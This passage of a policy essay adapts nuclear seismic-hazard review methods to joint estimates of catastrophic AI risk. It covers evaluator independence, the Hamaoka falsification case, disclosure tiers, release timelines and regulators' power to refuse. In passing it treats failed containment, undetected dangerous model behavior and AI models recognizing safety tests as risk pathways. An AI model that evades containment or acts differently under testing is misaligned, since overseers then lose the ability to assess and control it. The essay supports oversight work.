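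Under NRC's rules, the evaluators would decide which estimates to exclude, and the review panel would check their reasons. The outcome would depend heavily on who the evaluators were. Evaluators in seismology can often reject a model because it conflicts with earthquake recordings, but those in AI would more often have to rely on their own sense of what is plausible, which may be what the excluded person disputes.

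They should therefore exclude particular claims, not people or final estimates. Even if C's argument for 0.4 at containment failed, C's 0.5 for undetected dangerous behavior could still be sound. They should also publish the mean that would result from restoring each excluded view, as a separate calculation outside the tree. This would let readers see how much each exclusion mattered while respecting the ban on token weights.

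### One number or the whole range

The argument for publishing one number is that a company must either take the step or not, and a regulator enforcing a limit needs a single figure to compare with it. If the evaluators publish only a range from 0.1% to 10%, A can cite the bottom and C the top, and their disagreement continues. US nuclear plant design uses the mean for a similar purpose.

There is more reason to show the spread in AI than in seismology, because less evidence supports the weights. Suppose the limit is 3%. The step passes if the evaluators treat the two uncertainties as independent, which gives a mean of 2.2%, and fails if they treat them as linked, which gives a mean of 3.4%. A decision maker who saw only one of these means would not know that the decision depended on this assumption.

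Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among their workshop's participants that the field will need several risk models, and that differences between the models' results can reveal which assumptions matter most. They mention a weather forecasting method that weights each model by its record of accurate predictions. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but AI evaluators have no such record for catastrophes, so an average over AI risk models would still rest on judgment.

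The spread also helps evaluators decide what to research before an irreversible step. Suppose research could settle the right value for failed containment. In the six-branch tree, the mean would fall to 1.2% if that value were 0.1 and rise to 4.7% if it were 0.4. With a limit of 3%, the evaluators would expect a 30% chance that the research would lead them to stop a step they would otherwise have allowed. Whether to wait for it depends on what would be lost by delaying, which neither the mean nor the spread includes.

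A regulator could apply the limit to the mean but require the evaluators to publish every branch, the links they assumed and the views they excluded. If changing a weakly supported assumption moves the mean across the limit, the company should investigate that assumption before it acts. This rule would cause more delays than a limit on a single number, but a company cannot undo a step it has already taken.

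## Who would run, review and act on a joint AI estimate

A nuclear hazard study depends on institutions that the SSHAC process did not create. Scientists who don't work for the power company judge the models, everyone in the study shares the same data, and a regulator can refuse a license. AI developers have only partial versions of these, and they make decisions much faster.

### Sponsors who want a low answer

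Nuclear operators also gain from a low estimate, because stronger expected shaking can mean expensive reinforcement or no license. A recent Japanese case shows a risk of letting the company control the evidence.

Chubu Electric Power wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. It had to tell Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) how strong the shaking could be. The company said it had run 20 simulations under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had picked the simulation they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* adds that before 2018 the company had made several sets of 20 and submitted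 only one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the natural logarithm of the simulated shaking follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A company that properly generates ten sets of 20 simulations and submits the set with the lowest average would understate the shaking by about 10%. A company that starts with a simulation one standard deviation below the average and picks 19 others to match it would understate the shaking by 26%. A regulator who sees only the 20 chosen simulations would find it hard to detect either trick.

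The NRA did not detect the falsification, and in 2023 it considered the company's estimate "generally appropriate". World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that whistleblowers had raised concerns inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them. In February 2025 someone outside the company tipped off the regulator, which then demanded documents. A committee of outside lawyers later found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. In September 2026 the company withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026), citing Japanese media, reported in December that the regulator's staff had put the case in the most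 serious of four categories.

At Hamaoka, the company's own employees chose what to submit, so the case does not test the SSHAC process. SSHAC evaluators must record even the data they decide not to use, which would have made discarded simulations harder to hide. But they can record only what the company gives them. Chubu Electric was finally restrained by the tip and by a regulator that could carry out compulsory inspections and penalize anyone who refused to cooperate.

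AI developers face similar schedule pressure and have similar opportunities. A developer can run a safety test many times with different prompts and tools, then report the most reassuring result. Evaluators of a joint estimate would therefore need a log of every run, including those the developer considers failures. They would also need a way for employees to contact them without going through management.

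Outsiders already review AI systems, but developers largely control the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This makes some sense, since a developer knows when a model is ready to test, but it also lets the company with the most to gain decide how closely outsiders examine the model.

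METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. It has still criticized these companies, including Anthropic over its "very low" rating (METR, 2026). But even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to be careful about criticizing a company if it depends on that company's goodwill for future access.

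One remedy is to separate paying for the work from choosing who does it. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators at random from an approved pool. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment among the ideas that need more research. It would stop a developer from picking a sympathetic evaluator, but it would make little difference if the pool were small.

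### Whether there are enough evaluators

A Level 3 study with separate teams for misalignment, cyberattacks and biological weapons would need at least 15 evaluators and ideally five reviewers. If five developers each commissioned their own study, they would have to fill 100 positions, compared with 20 for a joint study. That is a practical reason to pool the work, even if the developers still disagree.

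Finding even 20 could be difficult. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. It also partners with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR's staff served as evaluators, the review panel and the regulators might rely on advice from the same small group. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought no organization should provide services to a developer and later audit it.

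Large companies have plenty of expertise but less independence. Microsoft's security testers examined GPT-5 with more than 70 experts before its release, but miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Former employees of AI companies know the systems well, but some still own shares.

The workshop's participants also noted that few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. The SSHAC process offers some help because NRC lets team members make up for one another's gaps, though it requires a study's leaders to have the full range of skills. A virologist who has never trained a model could work on such a team with an AI researcher who knows little biology.

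Current employees of the developers should probably serve only as proponents or resource experts. NRC usually handles conflicts of interest by documenting them and keeping any one organization from dominating a team. That is adequate for a seismologist who once consulted for a utility, but too weak for an evaluator whose savings depend on whether a model is released.

### Trade secrets and open challenge

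A SSHAC study relies on a shared database and open argument, but AI developers want to keep their training methods, security weaknesses and plans for unreleased models secret. Some of this information would also be dangerous if made public. For example, an attacker could use a detailed account of how a model could help someone attack a power grid.

Developers have already shared some of their material with outsiders. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control at each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR ran one exercise with four companies in February and March 2026 and lists another for August to October. Each company can show its material to METR without showing it to its rivals.

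The Royal United Services Institute, a British security research body, has studied how to give outsiders secure access to closed models before and after deployment. Its *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not regulators. A regulator that has to act on a joint estimate would need its own access, or would have to trust the evaluators' account of evidence it hasn't seen.

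Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favored tiered disclosure, which gives different groups different amounts of detail. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than the exact values in it, and less sensitive. For a joint estimate, the tiers might look like this:

| Material | Evaluators and review panel | Rival developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
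| Pathways, links and weights in the logic tree | Everything | Everything except details useful to attackers | Everything except details useful to attackers |
| Reasons for the weights | Everything | Summary | Summary |
| Test transcripts and incident logs | Everything | Nothing | Totals |
| Unreleased capabilities and launch dates | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |

A SSHAC study can tolerate some secrecy between rivals because the evaluators do most of the cross-examining. They can question developer B about its transcripts without showing them to developer A. But A's engineers may be best able to spot a flaw in B's monitoring, since they have built something similar. The evaluators could put A's questions to B in private and tell A whether the answers were satisfactory. This would be slower than an open workshop, and A would have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

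A developer may also stay silent because revealing a weakness before fixing it could lead to a lawsuit or a scandal. The workshop's participants suggested legal protection for developers that disclose risks in good faith. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA operates because airlines hesitated to share problems directly with their regulator. Legal protection should be narrow, because if it covered everything a developer told the evaluators, a company could disclose a serious weakness, release the model anyway and escape responsibility for the harm.

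Competition law is a further problem because the participants are rivals. US and EU law restrict agreements between competitors, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can also be illegal. Developers could probably discuss published evidence about risk with little difficulty. It would be legally riskier to tell one another what an unreleased model can do or when it will launch, and riskier still to agree to delay launches. A safety motive does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

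The safest arrangement is probably for an independent body to hold the confidential material and publish the estimate, and for each developer then to make its own decision. This gives up the coordinated pause that some developers might want, since each would still worry that the others will go ahead. A government could solve this by imposing the same limit on everyone. Developers could also ask competition authorities for their view before the study starts.

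### Years of study and weeks between releases

Outside testers of AI models work to short deadlines. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and delivered preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, so it had six days to act on the results. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and miclchen reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By autumn 2026, new models sometimes came out only weeks apart.

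A typical Level 3 study takes 30 months or more. One that began on the day OpenAI released GPT-5 would finish in February 2028 at the earliest, and by the end of June 2026 outside testers had already assessed at least three newer OpenAI models. A Level 2 study would also be too slow, because it usually takes at least six months. Even a three-round Delphi study, which needs no workshops, typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

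Evaluators therefore can't start from nothing for every AI model. Nuclear analysts partly solve this problem with regional studies, which NRC divides into two types. A "phased" study, such as the one of the central and eastern United States, produces a general model that smaller teams later adapt to individual sites. An "integrated" study includes the details of several known sites from the beginning. This costs more at first but can save money overall, because the sites don't each need a separate study afterward.

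A joint AI estimate would have to be mostly phased, because nobody can include the details of a model that doesn't exist yet. A standing team could maintain the parts that change slowly, such as the list of pathways, the links between them and the evidence on how harm escalates. When a developer proposed a new step, a smaller group would add the test results, permissions and safeguards for the system involved. METR's company-level exercises, about six months apart, are a reasonable starting point for the standing team's work.

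A refinement completed in two or three weeks would still be much less thorough than anything NRC accepts, since NRC requires at least a Level 2 study to adapt a regional model to a site. The comparison also favors AI, because a new reactor site has the same regional faults as its neighbors, while a new AI system may not have the same risks as earlier ones. Quick refinements would be reasonable only for systems that closely resemble those the standing model already covers. For any other system, the developer would have to wait for a longer study or proceed without a proper estimate. The evaluators should decide whether the resemblance is close enough, because a developer in a hurry will nearly always think its new system resembles the old one.

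Language models simulating panels of experts could help with the routine work. Lorenz and Fritz used such panels to update an earlier study of sea-level rise, giving them observations published after the study's human experts had finished. The same approach could identify which inputs a new test result affects, often within a day, so that human evaluators can spend their limited time on those inputs. Letting the panels set the weights would be a mistake, because their ranges often missed the truth.

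The evaluators would also have to decide when the standing model needs updating. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop preferred updating in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. Their examples of such events were a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new capability test and the failure of an important assumption. They did not agree on how often updates should happen.

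NRC's rules for regional studies suggest how to sort these events. Analysts refine the study for a single site when new information affects only that site, and revise the regional model when it affects several. By the same rule, a fault in one company's monitoring would change only that company's estimate, but evidence that AI models in general can recognize safety tests would change the standing model and every estimate that relies on it.

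Evaluators can work out some triggers in advance. In the invented six-branch example, they gave a weight of 0.3 to the possibility that containment fails 40% of the time, and the mean risk was 2.2% against a limit of 3%. If nothing else changes, the mean exceeds the limit once that weight rises above 0.51. The evaluators could publish this figure with the estimate, so that everyone knows before any incident that the step must stop if containment this poor becomes more likely than not.

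### Who can refuse

A nuclear hazard study matters because the regulator can refuse to let a reactor operate. In 2024 Japan's NRA declared the Tsuruga No. 2 reactor "unfit" to restart because its operator had failed to address the risk from possible active faults underneath it. ABC News reports that it was the first reactor the agency had rejected under safety standards adopted in 2013, and that the review had taken more than eight years. The NRA could keep the reactor shut without proving that the faults were active.

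AI developers, by contrast, can usually go ahead with a model unless someone has the power and the evidence to stop them. The European Union has the broadest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for them to model and estimate those risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the phrase. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines for non-compliance, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

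US states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their risk assessments and the precautions they take. New York's RAISE Act requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a developer to get a license before releasing a model. The federal government can still intervene, as it did with its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, but those models were already on the market.

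China's 2023 rules come closer to advance approval. They require a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion, though the assessments have focused mainly on content. Internationally, 16 developers at a 2024 summit in Seoul signed voluntary safety commitments, which also call for risk assessments but do not specify the methods.

When a step is irreversible, the power to recall a model is much weaker than the power to refuse permission. A recall can't retrieve copied weights, and it may come too late to stop risky internal use.

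Touzet and colleagues propose something closer to nuclear licensing. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for deployment. The estimate would then affect whether a system could be deployed. But the developer would still build the risk model, as Chubu Electric built its own case at Hamaoka, and the auditors would start from what the developer chose to include. In a SSHAC study, independent evaluators build the model themselves, which takes longer but gives a developer fewer opportunities to influence the estimate.

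### What an estimate can do without legal force

A joint estimate could still influence decisions that no regulator controls. A company's board could use it to question managers who want to go ahead, and an insurer could use it to price or refuse cover. In a lawsuit, it could show that a developer knew about a risk. In Europe, a respected joint method might gain some legal weight if regulators came to treat it as the "state of the art", a term the code of practice leaves undefined.

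Developers could also promise in advance not to take a particular step if the estimate exceeds a limit. But a company has the strongest reason to rewrite such a promise when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the promise is most useful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for committing to outside audits, but urged it to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

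Without legal force, the estimate might mostly serve to justify decisions that developers have already made. A company could commission it after announcing a launch date, when stopping would be embarrassing and costly. It could also look for a favorable panel. Suppose the risk of a step is close to the limit, and any competent panel has a 30% chance of putting it below. A developer that quietly commissions four independent panels then has a 76% chance of getting at least one estimate below the limit. It could publish only that one and say, truthfully, that independent experts had followed a recognized process.

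The endorsement is easy to misuse. A SSHAC review panel endorses a study, not the risk it estimates, but a press release could imply that the panel endorsed both. A company might also keep citing an estimate after changing the model or its safeguards.

Pressure can affect a joint body even when nobody acts in bad faith. Workshop participants discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines the results of many independent models, as a possible pattern for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of the danger. If a joint AI body needed every developer's approval to publish, its estimates might drift toward what the least worried developer would accept.

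Some precautions would take little effort. The evaluators could register the question, the limit and the planned decision date before they start, so that a second panel or a late change would be visible. They could publish every completed estimate and any reviewer's dissent without needing the developers' consent, leaving out confidential details. Each estimate could expire when the system or its safeguards change.

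A weak estimate that looks official may be worse than none, because it can make people less careful. But developers already publish their own ratings, so without a joint estimate people would usually be left with a developer's judgment of its own product. A joint estimate improves on that only if the evaluators are free to report that they could not reach a defensible answer in the time they had. A developer that has agreed to the process would then have to treat that report as a reason to wait.
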